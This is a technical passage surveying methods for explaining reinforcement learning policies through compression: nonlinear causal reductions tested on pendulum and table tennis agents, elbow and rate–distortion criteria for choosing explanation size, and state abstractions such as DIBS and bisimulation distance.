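The methods described so far mostly compress single states or actions. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead compresses all the states and actions of an episode into one number, chosen to account for changes in return. For a robot that sometimes fails, the number should be high in successful episodes and low in failed ones, and how it depends on the states and actions should suggest why some episodes succeed and others fail. The method extends a linear one, designed to explain scientific simulations, from *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023).

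### Shifting the actions

Both methods treat the system as a structural causal model, a list of formulas that compute each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. For an agent, these formulas are the policy and the environment's rules for the next state and reward. An intervention changes one or more of these formulas. Here, it adds a fixed amount $i$ to the result:

$$X = f(\text{causes}, \text{noise}) + i$$

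The agent applies the torque it chose plus a small shift, then reacts normally to whatever happens. Fixing the torque at a set value would instead remove the policy's influence on the torque at that step, and fixing many torques at once could hide the effects of earlier ones.

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a small random shift for each action in an episode.
2. Run the agent many times with these shifts and record the states, actions and returns. Repeat with many other sets of shifts.
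3. Define a map $\tau$ from the states and actions of an episode to one number, $Z$, and a map $\omega$ from the shifts to the amount by which they move $Z$.
4. Model the return as $Y = \alpha Z + \beta + \text{noise}$.
5. Train $\tau$, $\omega$ and the model of the return together, so that the small model responds to the shifts as the full system does.

A chain of three variables shows why there are two maps, the first for what to look at and the second for where a change would help. Suppose $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $X_3$, which affects the return, with each equal to the one before plus noise. The exact solution is $Z = X_3$, because every effect on the return passes through $X_3$. But $\omega$ gives equal weight to shifts in all three variables, because raising any of them by 2 raises both $X_3$ and the return by 2.

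Step 2 requires a lot of simulation. For each agent, Kekić and colleagues used 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. For an agent that swings up a pendulum, this took 2 billion simulation steps, 2,000 times as many as training the agent, so the method needs a fast simulator. They made the shifts as large as they could without significantly reducing the return. Much smaller shifts would be hard to detect among the noise, and much larger ones would produce behaviour unlike the agent's own.

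### Interventional consistency as a test of fidelity

A small model is interventionally consistent if applying the shifts to the agent and then computing $Z$ gives the same result as moving $Z$ directly in the small model. Exact agreement is rarely possible, so training minimises the consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[D\left(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\,\big\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\right)\right]$$

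$\hat P^{(i)}$ is the distribution of return and $Z$ in real episodes with shifts $i$, and $P^{(\omega(i))}$ is the small model's prediction. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated as if the real episodes followed a normal distribution with the same means and variances.

A model with zero loss would predict how the shifts change the return but couldn't predict any individual action, so the loss tests something different from action agreement. The loss is an average over shifts, so it can hide an error about a rare but damaging shift. Other researchers have proposed using the worst case instead, according to the linear paper.

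The loss is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a set of shifts lowers the average return by 3 and the model predicts a fall of 1. This error adds $(3-1)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the loss for the return, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return in the small model. That is 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 2, but only 0.005 if $\sigma$ is 20. When $\sigma$ is 20, a model that ignored the shifts would add only 0.011. Kekić and colleagues give no consistency loss for their pendulum and table tennis agents. An easier measure to interpret would be the share of the shift-related variation in average return that the model predicts on shifts not used in training.

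Two related papers use consistency to score simplified models. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) compares a neural network with a simpler causal model of it under sampled interventions, again using one map for states and another for interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives an error measure from the consistency requirement. This kind of test could also apply to the surrogates and policy graphs described earlier, if someone first defines what each shift means in the simplified model.

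### The normality penalty and the readable maps

Because $D$ compares only means and variances, a flexible map can satisfy it with a strange distribution. If $Z$ is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, it has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\int \left|F_i(x) - \Phi(x)\right|dx\right]$$

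$F_i(x)$ is the share of episodes in which $Z$, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, is at most $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. The penalty is about 0.54 for the two-valued $Z$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$, where $\eta$ weights the penalty.

In tests on artificial systems with three variables, the penalty greatly improved the maps when the shifts were weak compared with the noise, and made little difference otherwise. But the penalty may also blur a real division. For example, a table tennis robot either hits the ball or misses it, so two peaks in $Z$ could be correct.

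For the agents, the map is a sum of separate contributions from each feature $j$ at each time step $t$:

$$\tau(X) = \sum_j \sum_t \sum_k w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(X_t^j - \mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Each exponential is a bump centred on one value of the feature, and training sets its weight $w$. The bumps allow a middle value to be better than a high or low one, which a linear map can't express. A heat map for each feature shows how much every value at every time step adds to $Z$. The map $\omega$ has the same form.

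The sum cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a cart crashes only if it is moving fast and an obstacle is near. If neither reading changes $Z$ alone, the two together can't change it either. The model would have to spread the effect of the crash over both readings, so each would look harmful on its own.

### When the solution is unique

If many different maps fitted equally well, a heat map would say little about the agent. Kekić and colleagues prove that there is only one exact solution, apart from rescaling $Z$ or adding a constant, under these conditions:

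- An exact solution exists.
- Noise and shifts are added to the result of each formula, and the noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the states and actions.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as with normal noise.
- $Z$ has some effect on the return.
- The small model is consistent for every possible shift of every state and action variable.

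The proof compares two exact solutions. After adjusting for scale and constants, their values of $Z$ must have the same average under every shift, so their difference averages to zero wherever the noise is centred. The condition on the Fourier transform then implies that the difference is zero everywhere.

The experiments on agents don't meet these conditions. They shift only the actions, and the pendulum's physics is deterministic, so its angle has no independent noise. The linear paper shows why unshifted variables matter. If the three-variable chain is shifted only in $X_1$ and $X_2$, then $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ both give zero loss. For an agent, weight could similarly move between a torque and the angle it produces. Kekić and colleagues also conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of their possible range, infinitely many nonlinear solutions reach zero loss. It would be sensible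 to train the maps several times and rely only on patterns that recur.

A second theorem shows that exact solutions exist for one family of systems. Writing $f(X)$ for the part of the states and actions that their causes determine, $X - f(X)$ is the noise plus any shift. If the noise is normal and the target depends on $X$ only through a weighted sum of these remainders, then

$$\tau(X) = b^\top\left(X - f(X)\right), \qquad \omega(i) = b^\top i$$

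is exact, where $b$ holds the weights. Adding a shift $i$ raises $Z$ by exactly $b^\top i$. This is a narrow family. The pendulum's reward, for example, depends on its actual angle, whatever caused it.

Kekić and colleagues tested the method on 10 random systems from this family, each with nine causal variables and one target. For each system, they used 10 million sets of shifts and general neural networks for the two maps. The consistency loss fell almost to zero and the maps converged to the known solutions. This is good evidence that the training works when an exact solution exists and every variable receives shifts. The experiments didn't test the bump-based maps, or how well the method works without an exact solution.

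### Pendulum and table tennis agents

The table lists the main patterns that Kekić and colleagues found in trained agents.

| Agent | Pattern in the maps | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, policy A | Clockwise swings from the right earn more than anticlockwise swings from the left | Average return for each starting side |
| Pendulum, policy B | More negative torque would raise the return | Average position of the pendulum over time |
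| Table tennis | Swinging forward too early lowers the return | No separate check described |
| Table tennis | Balls that travel towards the outer edge or bounce near the net are harder | Positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket |

The pendulum agent can apply only limited torque, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the rewards from the remaining steps as the target.

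Policy A's bias is surprising because the task is symmetrical. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides, gives average returns of −30.38 for starts on the left and −28.01 for starts on the right, each with a standard error of 0.04. The starting position is random, so this difference is convincing evidence that the starting side affects the return. The linear method missed the bias. Its weights can show whether a larger angle is better or worse at a given step, but they couldn't separate the two kinds of swing.

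For policy B, $\omega$ indicates a specific correction, which is to add negative torque at the top. The pendulum often reaches the top, tips over in the positive direction and makes a full turn before coming back up. The recorded positions confirm this failure, and negative torque should oppose it. Kekić and colleagues don't report testing the correction directly by adding that torque in a separate run and measuring the return. The linear method found the same correction, so the extra flexibility made little difference here.

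The table tennis robot has a four-jointed arm driven by eight artificial muscles. In successful episodes, the main joint swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives. Missed balls passed above the racket more often than below it, and more often on the side towards the outer edge of the table. This fits the finding about difficult balls, but it only shows where the racket was when it missed. Miss rates for different ball paths would be a better test.

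Differences in episode length create another problem. An episode stops when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but continues until about step 125 to 135 if the robot misses. The researchers filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros, so a nonzero ball position at step 110 almost always means that the robot missed. $\tau$ could use these nonzero values to detect the failure without explaining it. The findings about the swing come from before contact, so this problem is less likely to affect them than the later parts of the heat maps.

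### One cause or several

Using a single variable was a choice made before training. An appendix to the nonlinear paper describes a general version with $n$ causes:

$$Y = \alpha_1 Z_1 + \dots + \alpha_n Z_n + \beta + \text{noise}$$

Each cause depends on its own non-overlapping group of states, actions and shifts, and the causes don't influence one another. Kekić and colleagues say the nonlinear method could work this way in principle, but would need extra penalties to keep the causes separate.

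The linear paper uses two such penalties. One penalises overlap between the variables used by different causes, and the other penalises putting all the weight on one cause. With both penalties, the method correctly separated two independent chains of variables. It also found horizontal and vertical motion as separate causes in a simulation of four masses joined by springs, where the target was the diagonal speed of the whole system. Without the penalties, horizontal velocities appeared in both causes.

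In these tests, the researchers set the number of causes to two, which they knew was reasonable. The linear theory defines a maximum, the largest number of causes for which the loss can still be zero, and proves that the solution with that number is unique under certain conditions. But the loss on real data is almost never exactly zero, and neither paper gives a rule for choosing the number in that case.

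The consistency loss can't settle the question either. In the linear theory, any exact solution with several causes gives an exact solution with one, since one can simply add them up:

$$Z = \alpha_1 Z_1 + \dots + \alpha_n Z_n$$

One variable is enough because there is only one target, no matter how many things affect it. A good fit with one variable is therefore not evidence that the agent's behaviour is one-dimensional. In PCA, by contrast, a second component reduces the error whenever the data vary in more than one direction.

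Adding up the causes can make failures that need different remedies look alike. In table tennis, the robot can miss the ball or hit it to the wrong place. Missing by 0.2 m earns a reward of −0.2, the same as a hit that lands 3.8 m or more from the target. Both failures may give a similarly low $Z$, although the robot needs better interception to fix the first and better aim to fix the second.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a faster swing reduces the loss from missed balls by 3 points but increases the loss from badly aimed hits by 3. Its total effect on the return is zero, so $\omega$ would make swing speed look irrelevant. The version with several causes wouldn't fully solve this, because each shift can act on only one cause, and a shift in swing speed affects both kinds of failure. A simpler fix is to run the method twice, once with the size of the miss as the target and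 once with the landing error. Both runs could use the same recorded episodes if these include the ball's landing point.

### Reading the single number

As with the 16 learned Atari features, having few dimensions doesn't make the explanation short, because a reader also has to understand $\tau$. The pendulum has three features (angle, angular velocity and torque), which give 225 readings over 75 steps. With 128 bumps for each reading, $\tau$ has 28,800 weights, while a linear map of the same readings would have 225. Both explanations have one dimension, but only the one with 28,800 weights revealed policy A's bias.

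The table tennis robot has 22 state features and eight actions. Over 150 steps, that gives 4,500 readings and, with 32 bumps for each reading, 144,000 weights. The reader sees these as 30 heat maps for $\tau$, with further maps for the shifts. Kekić and colleagues discuss six of the $\tau$ maps in the main text and pick out the important regions by eye.

Neighbouring weights are usually similar, so a reader doesn't have to examine each one. Even so, the useful explanation is the short list of regions someone picks from the maps, such as "the arm swings forward too early". One can test this list by setting the weights outside those regions to zero, refitting the small model and measuring how much worse it predicts the effects of new shifts.

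## Choosing the level of compression from an error curve

Every form of compression described so far has a setting for how much to keep, such as the number of features, clusters or motor patterns. One way to choose it is to build the explanation at several sizes, measure the error of each version on fresh episodes, and plot error against size. With the best set of readings at each size, the cart's curve is:

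| Readings kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with the wrong action | 8.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0% |

The horizontal axis should show the size of the finished explanation rather than the setting that controls it, because Koul and colleagues sometimes got larger machines from narrower layers.

### Fidelity targets, size limits and elbows

A fixed fidelity target means keeping the smallest version whose error is low enough. This works well when someone can say in advance how much error is acceptable, but the result depends heavily on how fidelity is measured. For the cart, an explanation that uses only the battery reading and leaves out braking meets a target of 95% agreement, but a target of 90% recall for every action requires all three readings.

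When the reader's time or the space on a display is the constraint, one can set a fixed size limit, keep the version with the lowest error within it, and report that error. With a limit of two readings, the cart's explanation uses the obstacle and the speed and leaves out charging. The stopping rule of local policy trees combines a target with a limit.

The elbow rule needs neither number. It looks for the point where the curve stops falling steeply and starts to flatten, on the reasoning that anything added after that point buys little. One common formula compares the improvement just before size $k$ with the improvement just after it:

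$$\delta_k = \frac{E_{k-1} - E_k}{E_k - E_{k+1}} - 1$$

$E_k$ is the error at size $k$, and a large $\delta_k$ marks an elbow. For the cart, $\delta_1 = 3.8/1.2 - 1 = 2.2$ and $\delta_2 = 1.2/3.8 - 1 = -0.7$, so the elbow is at one reading, the battery. The rule assumes diminishing returns, but for the cart, going from two readings to three removes as much error as going from none to one.

### Elbows in data without clusters

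The rule is most popular for choosing the number of clusters in k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and measures error as the sum of squared distances to those centres. Schubert (2022) argues against this use in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. The error falls as $k$ grows even when the data have no clusters, and the curves for clustered and unclustered data look much alike. The angle of a bend also depends on the scale of the axes. Multiplying every measurement by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100, which can move the elbow that a geometric formula finds, although the clusters stay the same.

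Schubert tested published formulas for choosing $k$ on artificial data, running each formula with a small and a large maximum $k$. The table shows some of the results for a dataset with 25 clusters and for a single bell-shaped cloud, where the correct $k$ is 1.

| Method | 25 clusters, $k$ up to 50 | 25 clusters, $k$ up to 100 | One cloud, $k$ up to 10 | One cloud, $k$ up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
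| Largest $\delta_k$ | 38 | 38 | 3 | 21 |
| Kneedle | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| AutoElbow | 9 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Angles between neighbouring points | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance ratio criterion | 25 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Bayesian information criterion, corrected | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The first four methods look for elbows, and none of them finds the 25 clusters. Several also give different results when the plot is extended to the right. The last two methods, the variance ratio criterion and the Bayesian information criterion, do better. The variance ratio criterion compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, adjusting for the number of clusters, but it is undefined for a single cluster. The Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty for every extra cluster.

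Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, tries to rescue the rule by adding a significance test. The statistic is $\delta_k$ again, the formula that gave 38 and 21 in Schubert's comparison, but the test no longer just takes the largest value:

1. Cluster the data at each $k$ and compute $\delta_k$.
2. Generate many datasets of the same size with no clusters, for example by spreading points evenly over the range of each feature.
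3. Compute $\delta_k$ for these too.
4. Find the share of them whose $\delta_k$ is at least as large as the real one. A small share suggests a genuine elbow.
5. Tighten the threshold to allow for having tested many values of $k$.

The comparison is necessary because evenly spread data also have a positive $\delta_k$. For such data in $D$ dimensions, $\delta_k$ is roughly $(1 + 2/D)/k$ when the dataset and $k$ are both large, so a bend at a small $k$ needs to be sharper than one at a large $k$ to count as evidence.

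A curve can also pass the test at several numbers of clusters, because large clusters may contain smaller ones. In Schubert's 25-cluster dataset, a measure that allows for the expected fall in error shows the greatest improvement at 8 clusters and the last worthwhile one at 25. Schubert considers both useful. For an agent, the smaller number might suit an overview and the larger one an investigation of failures.

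Even a real elbow in a clustering of states shows only that the states form groups. Pérez-Reche's test doesn't use the agent's actions, so it could miss a group that matters to the policy, for the same reason that PCA misses the battery. An error curve based on actions avoids this problem, but the test requires an error that never rises as the explanation grows, and fidelity on fresh episodes often gets worse again beyond some size.

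### Two to seven levels in textual explanations

Terra and colleagues published a curve of this kind, varying the number of levels per state feature from two to seven. The table averages over their tasks, but the return score leaves out the antennas because simulating them repeatedly was too slow. "Shared conditions" are conditions the explanation lists under more than one action, so a reader cannot tell from them what the agent will do.

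| Levels | F1 | Agreement | Number of conditions | Shared conditions | Return score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.1 | 74.7% | 14.8 | 2.9 | −39.1 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 78.5% | 15.7 | 1.3 | −36.6 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 76.8% | 17.6 | 1.2 | −29.0 |
| 5 | 75.1 | 80.2% | 20.3 | 0.8 | −32.5 |
| 6 | 75.1 | 79.8% | 21.3 | 0.6 | −34.7 |
| 7 | 74.3 | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.3 | −36.7 |

Almost any number of levels can be justified by some criterion. Two levels give the shortest explanation. Three levels mark the elbow of the F1 curve, which rises by 11.3 points up to there and then dips. Four levels give the best return, five the best agreement and seven the fewest shared conditions. Average recall, which the table omits, peaks at 77.7% with six levels. A target F1 of 75 would lead to choosing five levels, and a limit of 18 conditions would lead to choosing three.

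Five levels seem the best choice for describing the agent. Six levels give the same F1 with one more condition, and seven score only 0.8 points lower. When several sizes are this close, the smallest is a sensible choice. The case for four levels based on return is weaker than it looks. Four levels beat five by only 3.5, while what appears to be the same six-level setting scores −34.7 here and −31.7 in a later comparison in the paper, a difference of 3.0.

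F1 falls at seven levels, even though finer levels can express everything coarser ones can when the thresholds line up. The method clusters the states for each action, picks the number of clusters with the elbow method, and discards infrequent states, without searching for the best explanation at each size. At seven levels it happened to produce fewer conditions than at six, and those conditions covered fewer of the recorded states. The curve therefore reflects the method's weaknesses as well as the effect of size.

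Improving an explanation at its current size is worth trying before making it larger. In the valley task, going from five levels to six added 5.4 conditions and lowered F1 from 86.9 to 86.2. Keeping five levels and moving the thresholds to reduce shared conditions raised F1 to 87.7 and slightly reduced the number of conditions.

### Measuring size in bits

Levels, conditions, features and clusters are different units, so curves for different forms of compression are hard to compare. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. The entropy of a state is

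$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. A yes-or-no reading that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A reading that is nearly always "no" has much less, because one could usually guess it.

The cart's readings are independent, so the entropy of the full state is the sum of their entropies. Speed has 1 bit, the obstacle 0.47 and the battery 0.24, for a total of 1.71 bits.

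Let $Z$ be the compressed state, such as the group to which a state belongs. The mutual information between $S$ and $Z$ is the number of bits that $Z$ conveys about $S$:

$$I(S;Z) = \sum_{s,z} p(s,z)\log_2\frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}$$

If each state always belongs to the same group, this equals the entropy of the group. With one group per action, the cart's groups have probabilities of 0.912, 0.05 and 0.038, so the entropy is 0.52 bits.

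| Description of the cart's state | Bits | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.2% |
| Battery | 0.24 | 95.0% |
| One combined feature, "near and fast" | 0.29 | 96.2% |
| Three groups, one per action | 0.52 | 100% |
| Obstacle and speed | 1.47 | 96.2% |
| All three readings | 1.71 | 100% |

Grouping states by action saves 1.19 bits without losing any actions, while dropping the battery reading saves only 0.24 bits and loses every charge action. Grouping does better because a feature must be kept or dropped in every state. The cart's speed matters only near an obstacle, but an explanation that keeps the speed reading uses a whole bit on it, mostly on open road. Groups can distinguish speeds near obstacles and ignore them elsewhere.

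### The rate–distortion curve

Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, asks how few bits can keep the error below a given level. The error is called distortion and the number of bits the rate. If $d(s,z)$ is the error from describing state $s$ as $z$, the smallest possible rate is

$$R(D) = \min_{p(z \mid s)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(s,z)] \le D} I(S;Z)$$

The minimum is taken over all ways of assigning states to descriptions, including random ones. No explanation can fall below this curve, so the curve shows how much error is unavoidable for an explanation of a given size. If the distortion is the share of steps with the wrong action, the cart's curve falls from 0.52 bits at no errors to zero bits at 8.8% errors. At 5% errors the minimum is 0.18 bits, compared with 0.24 for the battery reading. Reaching the minimum would require assigning some states to descriptions at random, which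 makes little sense in an explanation, so a small gap above the curve is not a concern.

To find points on the curve, one minimises a weighted sum:

$$I(S;Z) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(s,z)]$$

A larger $\beta$ gives accuracy more weight relative to compression. For a given $\beta$, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best trade-off by alternating two steps. It assigns each state $s$ to descriptions $z$ with probabilities proportional to $p(z)\,e^{-\beta d(s,z)}$, where $d(s,z)$ is the error from describing $s$ by $z$, and then recalculates $p(z)$, which is how often each description occurs.

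Setting $\beta$ by hand is no easier than setting the number of groups. If each of the cart's states must belong to exactly one group, the best solution at $\beta = 5$ has a single group. At $\beta = 5.9$ it has two, braking and not braking, and at $\beta = 7$ it has all three. It is safer to compute solutions for many values of $\beta$ and choose from the resulting curve using a target or a limit.

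### State abstraction as compression

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) applies this theory to groups of states. Its setting is close to that of explanation, since a demonstrator with a fixed policy $\pi_E$ controls the task and the aim is to find the fewest abstract states that allow decisions similar to the demonstrator's.

Abel measures distortion with the information bottleneck, a method that counts only the information needed to predict some chosen variable. Here this variable is the demonstrator's action. If $\phi(s)$ is the group of state $s$ and $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that acts on groups, the method minimises

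$$H(\phi(S)) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\right]$$

over the states the demonstrator visits. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities. The algorithm, called DIBS, works as follows:

1. Assign states to groups at random.
2. Move each state to the group with the highest value of $\log p(z) - \beta D_{KL}$. The first term favours large groups, so small ones tend to empty.
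3. Recalculate each group's share of the visited states.
4. Set each group's policy to the weighted average of the demonstrator's action probabilities in its states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until almost nothing changes.

The result can be a local optimum, so different starting groups may give different answers.

Abel tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11 by 11 grid divided by walls into four rooms, where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns 1 for reaching the top right. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5% of the time. With $\beta = 0$ there was one group, and the resulting policy's value was about 0.45 below the demonstrator's. Two groups were enough to bring the value close to the demonstrator's. With $\beta = 1$ the method found four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement. Larger values of $\beta$ produced many more groups with no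 further gain in value.

In the Atari game Breakout, a neural-network version compressed the screen to 25 numbers. Return rose with $\beta$ but levelled off below the demonstrator's. Abel trained another network to redraw the screen from these numbers to see what they contained. The drawings showed the paddle and the shape of the brick wall when $\beta$ was high, but were much poorer when it was low. Abel notes, however, that such drawings may show what is easy to redraw rather than what the numbers represent, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to name compressed features.

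The thesis also claims that if the average divergence is at most $k$, the average loss of value is at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the largest possible value. The proof leaves out the effect of reaching different states later, and a simple example breaks the bound. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The original policy never falls, so its value is 100. A copy of it that falls with probability 2% per step has a value of about 34. The divergence in the states that the original visits is only 0.02, so the bound would limit the loss to 20, but the actual loss is 66. Running the compressed policy and measuring its return is therefore still necessary, even when the divergence is small.

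### When one group per action is not enough

Grouping states by action reproduces every decision with few groups, but Abel gives three reasons to group them differently. A stochastic demonstrator may have no single action per state to group by. Someone may need a smaller representation than this lossless grouping provides. Coarse groups can also make a task harder to learn, even if they are fine for representing a finished policy.

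Merging states that share a best action can prevent an agent from learning that action, as a chain of three states shows. The agent can go left, go right or stay. Staying in the last state earns a large reward and staying elsewhere earns almost nothing, so the best action in the first two states is to go right. Suppose we merge these two states and run R-Max, an algorithm that tries every action several times before fixing a policy. It tries left, right and stay in rotation. From the first state, left has no effect, right leads to the second state, and stay keeps the agent there. The next left takes it back, so it never reaches the last state. R-Max therefore estimates that no action leads out of the merged state, and the agent keeps collecting the tiny reward.

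An explanation can fail a reader in a similar way. From the merged state, the reader can correctly learn that the agent goes right, but not how many steps remain or whether the next move will reach the reward, because these differ between the two original states. The cart's three groups have the same weakness. "Driving" includes both a slow cart beside an obstacle and a fast cart on an open road, and only the first would have to brake if it sped up. Grouping by action is enough for a reader who only wants to know the current action, but one who wants to know what happens next, or what would happen if something changed, needs groups whose states also have similar consequences.

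### Bisimulation distance

Bisimulation groups states by their consequences, but requiring exact equality is too strict to be very useful. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* shows that grouping states that are only similar can still keep the loss within a polynomial bound. This requires measuring how similar two states are.

The version in Fernando Rosas's *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* compares pairs of a state and an action:

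$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(u,b)| + \gamma\, W\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\,p(\cdot \mid u,b)\big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where the distance between two next states is their own bisimulation distance. Because the definition is recursive, one sets all the distances to zero and recalculates them until they converge. In a deterministic task, $W$ is the distance between the two next states. If two pairs earn rewards of 1 and 0.9 and lead to states that are 2 apart, their distance with $\gamma = 0.95$ is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.0$.

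Comparing pairs also allows different actions to match. To compare two states, Rosas matches each action with the most similar action available in the other state. For example, a walker moves forward by swinging its right leg when its left foot is on the ground, and its left leg when its right foot is down. These movements are mirror images, but a method that compared only identical actions would treat the two states as unrelated.

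### Learning error and abstraction error

Rosas uses this distance to decide when an agent that is still learning should move to a finer abstraction. Let $\bar V$ be the values the agent has worked out so far within the abstraction, applied to the original states, and let $V^*$ be the true optimal values. Then

$$\max_s \left|\bar V(s) - V^*(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\right]$$

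The learning error is how much the values would change with another round of calculation inside the abstraction. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and the states that stand in for it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor in front is 20. If the learning error is 0.10 and the abstraction error is 0.03, the values are wrong by at most 2.6. More calculation can lower this limit only to 0.6, the part due to the abstraction error.

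Under the resulting refinement rule, the agent starts with a coarse abstraction and learns on it until the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. It then moves to a finer abstraction and carries over what it has learned.

To build the abstractions, Rosas sets separate budgets for information about states and about actions:

$$I(\bar S; S) \le c_1, \qquad I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) \le c_2$$

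$\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are the abstract state and action. The method looks for the abstraction with the least average distortion within both budgets. In practice it minimises a weighted sum, where $\beta$ weights distortion and $\lambda$ weights action information. All the experiments set $\lambda = 1$ and used a simpler solver that compresses states and actions together. They therefore measure how the information divides between the two but don't test controlling the budgets separately.

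A surrogate's error can usefully be split the same way. A surrogate that uses only the obstacle and speed readings can agree with the agent at most 96.2% of the time. If a fitted tree that uses them reaches only 93%, then 3.8 points of its error come from the missing battery reading and 3.2 from poor fitting. When most of the error comes from fitting, a larger tree or more data will help more than another feature. Plotting the lowest possible error alongside the measured error at each size shows whether to work on the features or the fit.

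### How much information the tasks needed

Rosas tested the method on three standard tasks. In this version of Four Rooms, the goal moves between rooms. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. For the first abstraction whose policy was optimal, the table gives the effective number of state–action pairs as a fraction of all pairs. That fraction is the product of the last two columns.

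| Task | State–action pairs | Exact grouping of pairs | Adaptive abstraction | State part | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Exact bisimulation of states alone merged nothing in any of the three. The adaptive abstractions are much smaller because they can discard differences in value that don't change the best action.

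The two parts of each fraction fit the tasks. In Four Rooms, the compression is mostly in the states. In Taxi, it is mostly in the actions, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. In DoorKey, it is in both. This could be the most useful result for someone planning an explanation, because it suggests whether to simplify the states or the actions first.

The compression is smaller when measured in bits than as a fraction of effective pairs. The effective number of pairs is 2 to the power of the mutual information, so keeping 0.318 of the pairs in Four Rooms means keeping about 9.0 of 10.7 bits. Taxi keeps 8.9 of 11.6 bits and DoorKey 7.3 of 10.2. That leaves roughly 530, 480 and 155 effective pairs respectively, far too many for a person to read as a list. Each task used a schedule of only five values of $\beta$, so somewhat smaller abstractions may also have been enough.

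A fourth test measured how the fraction changes with the size of the task. In SysAdmin, machines are arranged in a ring, and each is either working or down. A machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down, and at each step the agent can reboot one machine or do nothing. With $N$ machines there are $2^N$ states and $N + 1$ actions. As $N$ rose from 2 to 7, the share of information needed for 99% of the full return fell, while the distortion, relative to its maximum, stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging for larger tasks with a similar local structure, although the largest task tested had only 1,024 state–action pairs.

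Rosas also checked whether the abstract states in SysAdmin corresponded to anything a person could name. On average, they contained 47% of the information about how many machines were down and 44% about the patterns of three neighbouring machines. The abstract actions were harder to name. The best match was the condition of the machines around the one to reboot, but the actions contained only 0.43 bits, or 16%, of the information in that description. Any one of these names therefore describes the groups only partially.

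### From planning to explanation

These methods need a table of every state and exact knowledge of how the task works. The humanoid has 348 continuous readings, so its states can't all be listed in a table, and the distances would have to be estimated from samples. Rosas leaves this extension to future work, along with using the method to interpret trained agents.

Even in a small task, these abstractions don't describe the agent being explained, because bisimulation distance depends on the task's rewards and dynamics, not on the agent's policy. A good agent and a bad one in the same task would get the same distances, and an abstraction that preserves the best policy could erase the bad agent's mistakes. Policy-specific versions of the distance exist and would be a better starting point. DIBS already uses the demonstrator's actions, so it is more suitable for explaining an agent.

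The experiments also give every state–action pair equal weight, whereas the fidelity measures above mostly use visited states. Weighting the cart's eight states equally would raise the information in the full state from 1.71 to 3 bits, and in the action groups from 0.52 to 1.56 bits. Equal weights help preserve detail about rare situations, but they also use bits on situations that never arise.

Averaging the distortion can also hide a large error in one state. The bound on value error is based on the worst state, but the experiments use the average to determine when to refine. With equal weights, the worst state's error can be as large as the average multiplied by the number of states. In Four Rooms, which has 416 states, an average of 0.01 would allow an error of 4.16 in a single state. An error curve for an explanation should therefore plot the worst result for any action beside the average.

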